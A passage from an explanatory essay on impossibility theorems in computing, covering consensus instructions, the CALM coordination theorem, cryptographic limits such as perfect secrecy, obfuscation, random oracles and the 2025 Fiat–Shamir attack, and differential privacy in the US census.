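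Other designers keep certainty and change a different requirement. The Computer Systems Laboratory at Washington University built circuits that make both sides stop until the decision is complete, which gives up the deadline. Friedrichs and colleagues keep the deadline and let one bit stay undecided. They number clock readings so that neighbouring numbers differ in a single bit, so an undecided bit means only that the reading is between *x* and *x* + 1. They also choose logic that stops the uncertainty from spreading. For example, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 even if the other input is undecided. In their circuit for keeping clocks in step, the uncertain bit ends up adjusting an oscillator, where the only harm is a slight shift in frequency. *Codes for Metastability-Containing Addition (2026)* applies the same approach to arithmetic.

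### Which instructions can settle a race

Programs that share a computer's memory face a similar problem when two of them try to use the same data at once. The processor needs an instruction that settles which was first. In 1991 Maurice Herlihy showed how to rank such instructions by the largest number of processes that can reach consensus using the instruction together with ordinary reads and writes. He required the method to be wait-free, meaning that each process finishes in a limited number of its own steps even if all the others have stopped.

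Two processes cannot always reach agreement using only ordinary reads and writes. Suppose that P and Q could. As in the 1985 proof about consensus, they can start in a state from which both outcomes are still possible. Since they have to finish, they must reach a point where the next step decides the outcome, which is 0 if P moves next and 1 if Q does. There are three cases.

- One of the two steps is a read, say P's. It leaves the memory unchanged, so if P then stops, Q cannot tell whether P has moved. Q makes the same decision either way, but it should decide 0 if P moved first and 1 if P did not.
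- Both steps are writes, to different places. The memory ends up the same in either order, so the order cannot determine the outcome.
- Both steps are writes to the same place. If Q writes second, it erases what P wrote. If P then stops, Q again cannot tell whether P moved first.

All three cases are contradictory, so no such method exists.

An instruction called compare-and-swap makes agreement possible. In one indivisible step, it checks whether a memory location holds an expected value, writes a new value only if it does, and returns the value it found. The location starts out empty, and every process tries to replace "empty" with its own proposal. The first process succeeds. Every later one fails, gets back the first process's proposal, and adopts it. This works for any number of processes, and no process has to wait for another.

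Other common instructions fall in between. Test-and-set changes a 0 to a 1, fetch-and-add increases a number, and both return the old value. Each can bring two processes to agreement but not three. Roughly speaking, the loser of a race between two processes can identify the winner, but with three it can't determine which of the other two won. Herlihy also proved that an instruction that can bring *n* processes to agreement is enough to build a wait-free version of any shared data structure for those *n*. A processor designer therefore seems to need only one instruction, as long as it works for enough processes.

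But manufacturers had mostly chosen their instructions before the theorem appeared. IBM's System/370 mainframes offered compare-and-swap in the 1970s and Motorola's 68020 processor in 1984, while Herlihy presented the first version of the theorem in 1988. Several later processors offered compare-and-swap or a pair of instructions with the same power. Their designers may have known the theorem, but they also had a working precedent. The theorem explains why compare-and-swap was a good choice and gives designers a reason to keep including it, but it was not why manufacturers first adopted it.

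What a system needs also depends on whether its processes may wait for one another. If they may, ordinary reads and writes are enough to build a lock, as the early algorithms for mutual exclusion showed. Many programs accept the risk that a process will crash while holding the lock and block all the others.

The other assumption is that instructions act separately. In 2016 Faith Ellen and colleagues pointed out that two weak instructions can be strong together if both work on the same memory location. Suppose the location starts at 0. Processes that prefer 0 use fetch-and-add to add 2, and those that prefer 1 use test-and-set, which changes the number to 1 only if it is still 0. If the first process adds 2, the number stays even. If it uses test-and-set, the number is odd from then on. A process that gets 0 back knows it was first and keeps its own preference. The others choose 0 if the number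 they got back is even and 1 if it is odd. Any number of processes can agree in this way, although each instruction alone works for only two. A designer who had rejected both instructions because of their rank would have made a mistake.

### When can a program do without coordination?

Agreement takes time, especially between distant computers, so it helps to know which parts of a program don't need it. In 2010 Joseph Hellerstein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, proposed a test called CALM, for "consistency as logical monotonicity", and other researchers soon proved a version of it. A program can give consistent results without coordination exactly when it is monotonic, which means that new information may add to its output but never forces it to retract any. CALM is a characterisation theorem because it covers both when a task is possible and when it is not. A designer whose program passes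 the test knows that a coordination-free version exists.

Take the shopping cart again, in which Amazon's Dynamo could bring back a deleted book. Suppose that the servers instead keep a list of numbered actions:

1. Add a book for $20.
2. Add a lamp for $30.
3. Remove the book added in action 1.

Server A has received actions 1 and 2, and server B has received 1 and 3. Once they exchange lists, each has all three actions, whatever order the messages arrived in, and the book stays deleted. The list only grows, so maintaining it is monotonic and the servers do not need to coordinate.

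Checkout is different because the total is not monotonic. If A charges the customer $50 before it receives action 3, the shop has to retract that charge when the action arrives, because the right amount is then $30. No design can always get the total right without coordination. The cart page is not monotonic either, since the book appears on it and then vanishes, but a shop can tolerate a display that corrects itself.

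Server A could check with every other server for further actions, but then a single unreachable server would block the sale. A solution that needs less coordination uses the customer's browser, which has a record of what it has sent. When the customer clicks "buy", the browser accepts no more changes and sends an order that lists actions 1, 2 and 3. Any server that has the order and those three actions can charge $30, and nothing that arrives later can change the amount. A may still have to wait for action 3, but the order identifies the missing action, so A does not need to hear from every server. The theorem shows that the difficulty lies at checkout, but designers still have to come up with the idea of moving the decision to the browser.

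### From one query language to storage systems and programs

People applied CALM more widely than its proof justified. Hellerstein (2026) notes in *Complete CALM* that the original proof covered only programs in Datalog, a database query language, running on one particular model of a network. Two recent papers extend the approach in different directions.

Attiya, Enea and Román-Calvo (2025) call a storage system available if every copy of the data can answer immediately, without waiting for messages. In *Arbitration-Free Consistency is Available (and Vice Versa)*, they prove that this is possible exactly when the system's guarantees never depend on putting all operations, including simultaneous ones, into a single order. Messages can establish that one operation could have influenced another, but ordering two operations that could not have influenced each other takes coordination.

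For example, suppose two copies of a shop's database hand out order numbers with fetch-and-add. If neither waits for the other, both can hand out the same number, which no single order of the two operations could produce. Relaxing the guarantee does not always help. If a designer allows reads to miss up to a fixed number of the latest writes, two copies that don't communicate can still each accept more writes than that, and later reads will miss too many.

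The answer also depends on which operations the system offers. Attiya and colleagues describe a form of causal consistency that requires no waiting if users can only read and write values, but requires waiting if they use fetch-and-add. A designer therefore has to test the guarantee and the operations together. The general theorem relies on technical assumptions that hold in all the practical cases that the researchers know of.

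*A Framework for Consistency Models in Distributed Systems* (Almeida, 2024) proves a limit on systems that must always answer at once, called CLAM (not to be confused with CALM). In practice, designers of these systems must give up one of three properties: that users always see their own operations, that the system never goes back and re-executes past operations, or that all copies settle conflicts in the same order.

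*Complete CALM* extends the original test to any specification that lists the permitted outputs for each input, including specifications that permit several. For example, a system choosing a leader may be free to pick either of two candidates. If two computers choose different ones, no later output can be consistent with both choices. Hellerstein calls a decision that permanently rules out otherwise permitted outputs a commitment, and argues that the purpose of coordination is to make commitments. Earlier versions of CALM showed only that a non-monotonic program needs coordination somewhere. The new version identifies which commitments the program needs. In a database that runs on a consensus protocol such as Raft, for example, the shared log makes all of them when it fixes the order of commands. The copies of the database that carry out those commands need no further coordination, so adding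 any wastes time.

To apply the test, a designer first has to specify what each output means. Hellerstein's example is an election with three voters and two candidates, in which the first two ballots go to different candidates. If the system reports "no majority yet", the third ballot adds to that report without contradicting it, and the program is monotonic. If the system reports "no majority" as a final result, the third ballot can prove it wrong, so the system must close the polls before reporting.

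## How do cryptographers respond to a proof that a goal cannot be met?

Several of the most natural goals in cryptography are provably out of reach. Cryptographers usually can't ignore rare failures the way database designers sometimes can, because an attacker may look for the rare case and cause it on purpose. They have responded by assuming that attackers have limited computing power, by settling for weaker definitions of security, or by giving everyone access to something they all trust. They have also kept using one popular method, the random oracle, despite a theorem against it, and an attack on a commercial product in 2025 tested that decision.

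### A key as long as the message

Suppose a general wants to send an officer one of four orders, written as 00, 01, 10 or 11. The two share a secret key. An eavesdropper sees the encrypted order and knows the encryption method, but not the key. The method has perfect secrecy if seeing the encrypted order does not change how likely the eavesdropper thinks each order is.

Shannon (1949), in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Suppose a general encrypts one of four possible orders with a one-bit key. An eavesdropper can try both keys, which gives at most two orders, and so learns that the general did not send the others. To keep all four orders possible, each needs a different key, which takes four keys, or two bits. In the same way, a message of *n* bits needs 2^*n* keys, or *n* bits of key.

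A key of that length is also enough. In a method called the one-time pad, the general flips each bit of the order where the key has a 1. With the key 11, the order 01 becomes 10. If an eavesdropper sees 10, the order could have been 00 (with key 10), 01 (with key 11), 10 (with key 00) or 11 (with key 01). If the general chose the key at random, all four orders are as likely as they were before the eavesdropper saw the message.

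The key is safe for only one message. If the general uses it twice, the eavesdropper can compare the two encrypted orders and see where the original orders differ. A government can send its embassies books of random keys, but a web browser cannot collect in advance, from every site, a key as long as all the data the two will ever exchange.

Shannon's theorem allows the eavesdropper unlimited computing power, which is enough to try every key. Modern cryptographers assume instead that the eavesdropper's computing power is limited. A typical key has 128 bits, however long the message is, and a computer that tested a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. Douglas Stinson's textbook *Cryptography* suggests calling a system computationally secure if the best algorithm for breaking it needs at least some very large number of operations, and adds that nobody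 can prove this of any known practical system. Users of short keys therefore rely on an unproved assumption that no shortcut exists. Someone who records their messages today may also find a shortcut decades later, a risk that the one-time pad avoids.

### Settling for a weaker definition

A company may want to sell a program without revealing how it works, perhaps because the code contains a secret key. An obfuscator would rewrite the program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand its code. Ideally the result would be a "virtual black box", meaning that people who have the code can learn from it only what they could learn by running it on inputs of their choice.

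Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001) that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their counterexample starts with two programs that contain the same long, random password and the same long, random reply. The lock program outputs the reply if its input is the password, and 0 otherwise. The tester program takes another program as its input, runs it on the password, and outputs 1 if it gets the reply, and 0 otherwise.

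Suppose the company may have swapped the lock program for a dummy that always outputs 0. A customer with the code can find out by feeding the suspect program to the tester, which outputs 1 for the lock and 0 for the dummy. A customer who can only run the programs has no code to feed in, and running the suspect program doesn't help because the lock also outputs 0 unless the customer guesses the password. So the code reveals something the customer can't learn by running the program. Scrambling the code can't prevent this, because the scrambled lock still has to work when the tester runs it. The full proof combines the lock and the tester into one program.

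Like Turing's proof, this one uses a program as input to another program. It rules out a general obfuscator with the black-box guarantee, but leaves open whether an obfuscator could protect some particular useful program.

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same length always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell in any feasible time which of them an obfuscated program came from. The lock and the dummy give different outputs for the password, so the new definition does not cover them and the counterexample does not apply. Such an obfuscator is easy to build if it has unlimited time to run. It can replace each program with the shortest one that behaves the same way, taking the first in alphabetical order if there are several, so two programs with the same behaviour always produce the same result.

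This guarantee is useful even though the shortest program might be easy to read, because an efficient obfuscator of this kind hides about as much as any rewriting of similar length could. If another rewriting hid more, the company could obfuscate that version instead, and nobody could tell the result from an obfuscation of the original. Researchers proposed the first efficient candidate in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai based a construction on well-studied assumptions. The known constructions are efficient only in the theoretical sense and are far too slow for ordinary software.

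A recent change of definition concerns zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why. Quanta Magazine's *How Unknowable Math Can Help Hide Secrets* (2026) gives the example of a prover who has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The prover covers the regions, the verifier picks a border, and the prover uncovers the two regions on either side. They repeat this many times, and the prover swaps the colours before each round. The verifier would almost certainly catch a bluffing prover, but an honest one reveals only that the two regions differ, which the verifier already expected. The usual definition of zero knowledge makes this precise by requiring a simulator, a program that can imitate the whole conversation without knowing how to colour the map.

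In 1994 Oded Goldreich and Yair Oren proved that a zero-knowledge proof cannot be a single written document. Zero knowledge requires a simulator, which in this case would be a program that writes convincing proofs that a map can be coloured, without knowing a colouring. Its proofs would pass if the map can be coloured and fail if it can't, because a sound system does not accept proofs of false statements. Running the simulator and checking its proof would therefore be a quick way to find out whether a map can be coloured, and computer scientists believe no quick way exists.

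Rahul Ilango, then a graduate student at MIT, got around this with a weaker definition, under which the proof need not have a simulator as long as nobody can feasibly prove that it has none. The prover writes a proof of a slightly different statement, that the map can be coloured unless there is an efficient way to find a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics. Anyone with such a contradiction could write the proof without a colouring, and so act as a simulator. Mathematicians are confident that no such contradiction exists, but they think any proof of this would be too long to write down. An attack that extracted secrets from the prover's proof would show that it has no simulator, which nobody can feasibly show. Sahai, who was not involved, told Quanta Magazine that it is hard to think of a real situation in which this guarantee would not be good enough.

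Differential privacy, the privacy standard used in the 2020 US census, likewise replaced a stronger goal that a proof had ruled out. In all these cases the weaker definition still has to protect users, and the impossibility theorem can't show whether it does.

### A string that everyone trusts

Long before Ilango, cryptographers had another way to fit a zero-knowledge proof into one document, which was to give the prover and verifier a common reference string. Both must trust that somebody drew this string at random in a specified way. Cryptographers also used a common reference string to get around an impossibility theorem about commitments.

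A commitment is a digital sealed envelope. In an auction, it hides a bidder's bid until the bidder opens it, and the bidder cannot change the bid in the meantime. A protocol that is secure when run alone may still fail when run alongside others. With some schemes, a rival can turn Alice's envelope into one containing a bid one dollar higher without knowing her bid, and can open it once she has opened hers.

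In *Universally Composable Commitments*, Canetti and Fischlin (2001) sought a protocol that behaves like an ideal commitment service no matter what other protocols run at the same time. They proved that no such protocol exists for two parties who can only exchange messages with each other.

The impossibility comes from how cryptographers show that a protocol behaves like an ideal service. They build a simulator that plays the receiver's part and passes the sender's bid to an imaginary, perfectly honest service. The service needs the bid when the sender commits, so the simulator has to work it out from a sealed envelope. If the simulator sees only what an ordinary receiver sees, an ordinary receiver could work out the bid the same way, and the envelope hides nothing. Older definitions let the simulator rewind the sender and try again, but that is not possible if the sender may be in the middle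 of other conversations.

A common reference string gives the simulator an advantage that real receivers lack. In the proof, the simulator chooses the string together with a secret key that opens commitments, whereas in real use the string comes from a trusted source and nobody has the key. Canetti and Fischlin used such a string to build commitments with the security they wanted.

Security now depends on where the string comes from. Whoever generates the string and secretly keeps the key can read every bid. In some systems for proving that computations are correct, a dishonest generator can forge proofs of false statements. Such a forger could have created money in the cryptocurrency Zcash, so Zcash had several people each generate a share of the secret and destroy it. Forgery would then have required all of them to cheat. The string must also have exactly the specified distribution. In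 *Cryptography from Sunspots*, Canetti, Pass and shelat point out that existing security analyses fail if the distribution is even slightly off, which rules out many natural sources of randomness. They study how to use imperfect sources.

Other researchers responded to the same theorem by changing the definition of security. In *Adaptive Hardness and Composable Security in the Plain Model from Standard Assumptions*, Canetti, Lin and Pass need no trusted infrastructure except a way to know who sent each message. Their definition gives the simulator far more computing time than the attacker has. Anyone who buys a two-party protocol that supposedly stays secure alongside any other protocols should therefore ask either who generated the string or what the seller means by "secure".

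### The random oracle

A hash function is a public program that turns data of any length into a short string, often 256 bits long, that looks random and is hard to trace back to the data. Proving that a protocol is secure with a real hash function is often very difficult. In *Random Oracles are Practical*, Bellare and Rogaway (1993) proposed that designers first prove the protocol secure when everyone consults a random oracle, an imaginary box that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer if the question is repeated. The designers then replace the oracle with a well-chosen hash function.

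The random oracle method produces simple, fast protocols, and it is now so common that the cryptographer Ran Canetti finds it hard to name an application whose security analysis doesn't use it. But no hash function is a random oracle, because everyone can read its code, and the code determines every output in advance.

*The Random Oracle Methodology, Revisited* (Canetti, Goldreich and Halevi, 1998) presents signature and encryption schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Bellare and Rogaway had already warned that a proof with a random oracle does not guarantee that the real protocol is secure. The schemes also disproved a weaker claim that many cryptographers believed, that such a proof rules out flaws in the protocol's structure, so any attack would have to exploit a weakness in the particular hash function.

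The signature scheme is a secure scheme with a deliberate flaw added. Before signing a message, the signer runs the message as a program, with the message itself as input, and compares the output with the message's hash. If the two match, the signer publishes the secret signing key. Otherwise, the signer signs as usual.

The trap is harmless with a random oracle because the oracle's answer is random, so a program's output would match it with a probability of about 1 in 2²⁵⁶. With a real hash function, an attacker can ask for a signature on the hash function's own code. The signer runs the code on itself, gets the hash of the message, and reveals the key. Because the attacker supplies the code, the same scheme fails with every possible hash function.

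The signer must finish within a fixed time limit, but some hash functions would take longer than that to run. The attacker therefore attaches a short proof of the program's output, of a kind Silvio Micali had devised, and the signer checks the proof instead of running the program.

### Three authors, three conclusions

Nobody would put such a trap in a product by accident. Canetti and colleagues called their schemes "unnatural" and did not suggest that any published scheme had the same flaw. But they showed that the trap can be added to almost any scheme without making it less secure in the ideal world. They disagreed about what this result implied, so they ended the paper with three separate conclusions.

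Canetti concluded that the random oracle is a bad abstraction. Ordinarily, a security proof shows that anyone who breaks the protocol could also solve a well-studied hard problem, such as the Diffie–Hellman problem behind many key exchanges. A proof that relies on a random oracle doesn't show this for real versions of the protocol, because someone might break every one of them without getting any closer to solving the problem.

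Goldreich thought the method was useful only as a sanity check. A scheme that is insecure even with an ideal hash function should be rejected, but passing the check is no evidence that a scheme is secure. Because so many people misunderstood this, Goldreich advised researchers to leave proofs that assume an ideal hash function out of their papers for now.

Shai Halevi was uneasy because the theorem did not explain why the random-oracle method seemed to work so well. Perhaps some schemes in use were insecure and attackers had not yet found out, though this would become less likely with each year without an attack. Or perhaps these schemes shared some unidentified feature that made the method reliable for them. In the meantime, Halevi preferred standards built on schemes with random-oracle proofs to those built on schemes without such proofs, and hoped to see "less artificial" examples of failure.

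Most practitioners followed Halevi. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *The random oracle model*, defended that choice two decades after Bellare and Rogaway's proposal. They regarded the counterexamples as artificial and found no evidence that a protocol is weak in the real world because its proof needs a random oracle. They also described several attempts to avoid random oracles that had produced protocols with weaknesses the originals did not have. This is a good argument against treating the 1998 theorem as a ban on the method, since designers have to use something and the alternatives may be worse. But the claim that the counterexamples are artificial applied only to those known at the time, and a natural one would overturn it.

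### Letting a hash function ask the questions

The natural example came from the Fiat–Shamir transformation, which Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir proposed in 1986. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains it with a student who has solved 100 homework problems and a professor who wants to check only ten. The student commits to all 100 answers before the professor picks ten at random. This satisfies the professor, but strangers might suspect the two agreed on the ten beforehand.

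In Fiat and Shamir's method, the student hashes the commitments, and the result determines which problems to check. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so the student can publish the whole proof without talking to anybody. Changing an answer changes the commitments, which changes the choice of problems. The student could still try many versions until one passed by luck, so real systems make a lucky pass far less likely than it would be with ten problems.

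David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern proved in 1996 that the Fiat–Shamir transformation is secure with a random oracle. In the early 2000s other researchers deliberately designed protocols for which it fails with every real hash function. Meanwhile the transformation spread, especially to blockchains. Blockchains are slow, so untrusted outside computers do most of the computation and must supply a Fiat–Shamir proof that each result is correct.

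In 2024 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports one of the largest blockchains, planned a bounty for attacks on Fiat–Shamir proofs that use a hash function called Poseidon. It sent a draft announcement to the cryptographer Ron Rothblum, who replied that the wording was too loose because cryptographers had long known of protocols that fail with any hash function. Rothblum was startled to learn that the foundation's own cryptographers did not know this work, which meant that at least some people who relied on Fiat–Shamir had never considered the theorem.

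### How to prove a false statement

Rothblum then worked with two of them on *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025). The paper attacks a proof system based on GKR, a protocol named after Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum, Ron's brother. The system is meant to show that some secret input makes a given program produce a given output.

Suppose the program outputs two numbers. The verifier treats them as the heights of a straight line at positions 0 and 1, and checks the line's height at a random position *r*. If the prover lies about the output, the claimed line differs from the true one, so they meet at one position at most. With around 2¹²⁸ possible positions, the verifier will almost certainly pick one where the lines differ, and the rest of the protocol will expose the lie.

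In the Fiat–Shamir version, *r* is the hash of three things: a short digest of the program, the claimed output, and a commitment to the secret input. The attacker writes a program that does the following:

1. Take the secret input and treat it as the digest of some program.
2. Compute a commitment to that input, then hash the digest, the output "0, 0" and the commitment. Call the result γ.
3. Output γ and γ − 1.

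The two outputs always differ by 1, so the program never outputs "0, 0". The attacker claims that it does, and uses the program's own digest as the secret input. The program then computes the same hash as the verifier, so γ equals *r*. If *r* is 7, for example, the true outputs are 7 and 6. The line through them falls by 1 at each step and reaches 0 at position 7, where the verifier checks it. The claimed line is 0 everywhere, so the two lines agree at that position. Everything the attacker still has to prove is true, so the verifier accepts the false claim every time.

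The program has to take the digest as an input because writing it into the program would change the program, and therefore the digest. The 1998 signature attack used the same trick, giving a hash function its own code as input. The random-oracle proof did not reveal the weakness because an oracle has no code, so no program can contain it and work out the verifier's question in advance.

A program that outputs γ and γ − 1 would look odd to anyone who read it, but Khovratovich and colleagues can also alter almost any program so that it computes the same function yet lets them prove whatever output they like. A homework checker altered in this way would still grade every assignment correctly, so testing it would not reveal the problem, but a student with wrong answers could prove that they had passed.

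### What the attack needs

The attacker has to choose the program or tamper with it. The program must also be able to compute the hash function and the commitment within the limits of the proof system. This is plausible because many systems save work by having one proof confirm that others are valid, and a program that checks proofs has to compute hashes. Finally, GKR is efficient partly because the prover does not commit to the program's intermediate steps, and the attack exploits this. Khovratovich and colleagues do not think the attack works when developers use GKR for a few very simple, fixed calculations.

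Before they published the paper in January 2025, they told Polyhedra, a company whose Expander software uses a proof system of this kind. Polyhedra quickly issued a patch based on a remedy from the paper, which ensures that the programs are too simple to compute the hash function. A month later Gal Arnon and Eylon Yogev proposed another modification with the same aim. Like the eBPF verifier and the simple data formats of LangSec, these remedies limit what a program or a message can express.

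Searching programs for the hash function's code would not be enough, because a proof system might allow a general-purpose program that runs whatever code it receives as input. The attacker could then hide the malicious code in the secret input without changing the program. Khovratovich and colleagues also stress that they know of no attack on their own remedy but do not know whether it is secure.

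Experts disagreed about the danger. In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier expected no practical attacks and called the new situations only slightly less weird than the old ones. In *How to prove false statements? (Part 1)*, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, also found the attack contrived, although real. Justin Thaler of Georgetown University and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz thought developers were unlikely to choose a malicious program, because others would run faster. Canetti replied, in effect, that programmers often adapt complex code for new systems, and that somebody could slip in the malicious part unnoticed. Yogev told Quanta Magazine that an attacker could easily use the method to steal money.

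Much of this disagreement depends on who supplies the programs. Thaler's view is reasonable if a company writes and reviews a single program of its own. But the fact that honest developers would choose faster programs is not reassuring if strangers can submit theirs.

More ordinary mistakes have already led to attacks. Some developers left the statement being proved out of the hash, which lets a cheating prover see the verifier's question first and then pick a false statement to suit it. Thaler was more worried in the near term about bugs like this, which developers can fix without settling the dispute over random oracles.

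### Was the old theorem right after all?

No one doubted the 1998 theorem, but it showed only that some schemes with random-oracle proofs are insecure. Cryptographers had to judge whether any useful scheme was among them. The 2025 attack shows that at least one kind of scheme in commercial use was among them, so cryptographers can no longer dismiss every counterexample as artificial. The attack is the more natural example Halevi asked for, and it lends some support to his suggestion that part of the method's success was a mirage.

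The attack does not show that random-oracle proofs are worthless, or that Fiat–Shamir is insecure wherever people use it. Fiat and Shamir designed the transformation for identification and signatures, and the attack does not carry over to that setting because the statement concerns a specific mathematical problem and nobody gets to submit a program. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, Kalai reports a proof, found with three colleagues, that Fiat–Shamir is sound for the GKR protocol under standard assumptions. This proof does not contradict the attack, because results of this type use hash functions built for the purpose and mostly cover computations without a secret input, whereas practical systems generally use faster hash functions and need the secret input.

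Hovhannisyan, Asaturyan and Hovhannisyan (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Poseidon-Based Fiat-Shamir Protocols*, tried several natural ways of exploiting the algebraic structure of the Poseidon hash function, and none worked. This is mildly reassuring about Poseidon, but the 2025 attack does not require any weakness in the hash function, so a stronger hash function would not stop it.

*How to prove more false statements* (Fenzi, 2026) extended the attack to systems outside the GKR family. In many modern systems, a developer writes an ordinary program, and software converts it into the equations that the prover has to satisfy. If the first Fiat–Shamir question depends on the program but not on the equations, an attacker can prepare convincing answers in advance and write a program that generates equations to fit them. Variants of two well-known proof systems, Spartan and Aurora, are vulnerable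 to this.

The remedy is to compute the first question from the equations themselves. Fenzi proved that a system repaired this way is as sound as the same protocol with equations that no program generated. The proof does not establish whether that protocol is sound with a real hash function.

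## How did a theorem about leaking statistics change the United States census?

The US Census Bureau publishes statistics about everyone in the country, but federal law forbids it to reveal any one person's answers. A theorem from 2003 shows that enough accurate totals reveal almost all the records behind them, although statistical agencies had long assumed that combining people's answers in tables did much to hide them. The Bureau tested this risk on its own 2010 tables, and in 2020 it added random noise to the detailed counts it published for areas within states. In June 2026 the government banned such noise.

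### How accurate totals give records away

Cynthia Dwork, a computer scientist who also co-wrote the work on partial synchrony, explains in *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis* that publishing statistics can endanger privacy even if an agency controls access to its data perfectly.

Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim studied a database in which each of *n* people has one secret bit, for example 1 if they were born abroad and 0 if not. An analyst can name any group of people and ask how many of them have a 1. Each answer may be wrong by up to *E*.

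An attacker who gets an answer for every possible group can search for a list of bits that fits all the answers to within *E*. The search succeeds because the true list fits. For the group of people wrongly given a 1 by the attacker's list, the true count is 0 and the attacker's count is the size of the group. Both counts are within *E* of the answer for that group, so it has at most 2*E* members. The same argument applies to people wrongly given a 0, so the attacker is wrong about at most 4*E* people. If a database holds 1,000 people and its answers are off by up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 people right.

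Nobody could ask about every group, since 1,000 people can form 2^1000 groups. But Dinur and Nissim found a fast attack that needs only somewhat more than *n* randomly chosen groups, as long as the errors are much smaller than √*n*. Suppose a candidate list is wrong about a tenth of the people. In a random group, the wrong 1s and wrong 0s may partly cancel, but they usually leave a difference on the order of √*n*. Answers with much smaller errors than that rule out the list. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, so a database that answers to within 10 people is far too accurate to prevent the attack.

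One way to limit the leak is to answer fewer questions. Dwork and Nissim point out in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that as databases grow, it becomes realistic to limit queries to a number that is small compared with the number of records. But the 2010 census published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, according to *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023). Just 34 of its 180 sets of tables contain 5 billion numbers that cannot be derived from the others by adding and subtracting, or about 16 per resident.

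The theorem did not prove that the census was vulnerable, because its fast attack uses random groups and the census sorts people by block, age, sex and race. (A block is the smallest area in the census, often a single city block.) But a made-up block with four residents shows how such tables can combine. Suppose the Bureau publishes three of them:

- **Sex and age:** one boy, one man, two women
- **Age and race:** one Black child, one Black adult, two White adults
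- **Sex and race:** one Black male, one White male, one Black female, one White female

The only child is a boy, and the only child is Black, so the boy is Black. He is the one Black male, so the man is White. That leaves one Black woman and one White woman. No table gives the man's race, but anyone who knows that only one man lives on the block can work it out. If the Bureau had changed each number at random by one or two, many different sets of residents could have produced the tables.

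### What no useful release can promise

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that no useful database can guarantee this.

They illustrate the problem with the height of Terry Gross, an American radio host. Suppose an attacker has heard that Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That alone reveals little, but once somebody publishes the average height of Lithuanian women, the attacker can calculate Gross's exact height.

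The proof generalizes this trick by using a one-time pad whose key is information that only the release provides. Somebody who knows both a person's secret and what the release will contain encrypts the secret with this key and gives the result to the attacker. This tip reveals nothing by itself, but the attacker can decrypt it once the release is out. Dwork and Naor showed how to turn whatever the attacker learns from a useful release into nearly random bits for the key. Error-correcting codes make the method work even if the release contains noise.

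Published statistics have this problem because any reader may be the attacker, and no key separates intended readers from eavesdroppers as it does with ordinary encrypted messages.

Dwork and Naor admitted that their attacker was "arguably contrived" and did not want researchers to give up on limiting disclosure. They pointed out that the leak in the height example happens even if Gross is not in the database, so it makes little sense to blame it on the use of Gross's data. An agency can promise that taking part makes almost no difference to what its statistics reveal about a person, even though it can't promise that they will reveal nothing.

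### One noisy count

Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith had shown in 2006 how to keep a promise of this kind, now called differential privacy. Take any two databases that are identical except that one includes an extra person. A randomised method *K* for publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair *D*₁ and *D*₂ and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*K*(*D*₁) is in *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*K*(*D*₂) is in *S*]

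The smaller ε is, the less one person can affect the output. With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no result can become more than 1.65 times as likely because one person took part.

Suppose the Bureau wants to publish how many residents of a block are over 85. The true count is 3 if it includes Mrs Lee and 2 if it doesn't. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the Bureau can add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε = 2. The probability of an error falls by a factor of e for every 2 further from zero. The standard deviation is 2√2, or about 2.8, and the noise exceeds 5 in either direction about 8% of the time.

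A published count of 6 is 3 away from the true count if the data includes Mrs Lee and 4 away if it doesn't, so it is e^(1/2), or 1.65, times as likely if she is included. A published 0 is 1.65 times as likely if she isn't. An attacker who knows everyone else's age still can't tell with any confidence whether Mrs Lee was counted.

An error of 2.8 people makes a count of 3 unreliable but hardly matters for a city. If the Bureau adds noise separately to 10,000 block counts and someone sums them, the errors mostly cancel, and the error in the total has a standard deviation of about 280 people. The privacy loss across all the blocks is still 0.5, because each person lives in only one.

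Privacy loss adds up when several statistics cover the same people. If the Bureau published 100 separate noisy versions of the count on Mrs Lee's block, anyone could average them and cut the typical error to about 0.3. The privacy guarantee would weaken from ε = 0.5 to ε = 50. An agency therefore sets a total ε, called the privacy budget, and divides it among its tables, so each table needs more noise as the number of tables grows.

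### The experiment on the 2010 census

In 2010 the Census Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping the records of some households with those of households elsewhere. It then published exact counts from the swapped file, even for blocks with a single resident. It was much stricter about individual records, releasing only a tenth of them and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people. If anyone can reconstruct records from the tables, these rules conflict, because the tables reveal records that the Bureau would not release directly.

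Abowd and colleagues, most of them current or former Bureau staff, tried to reconstruct individual records from the 34 sets of tables. Each published count can be written as an equation for the number of records with certain characteristics, and ordinary optimisation software can search for a set of records that satisfies all the equations. The tables give the exact number of men and women on each block in each of 38 age groups, so only race, ethnicity and exact age within a group remained uncertain. For a real block in Alabama with 16 residents, only one set of records fitted the tables, except that exact ages could vary within the age groups.

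The same was true of 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people. An attacker could verify this without seeing any confidential data.

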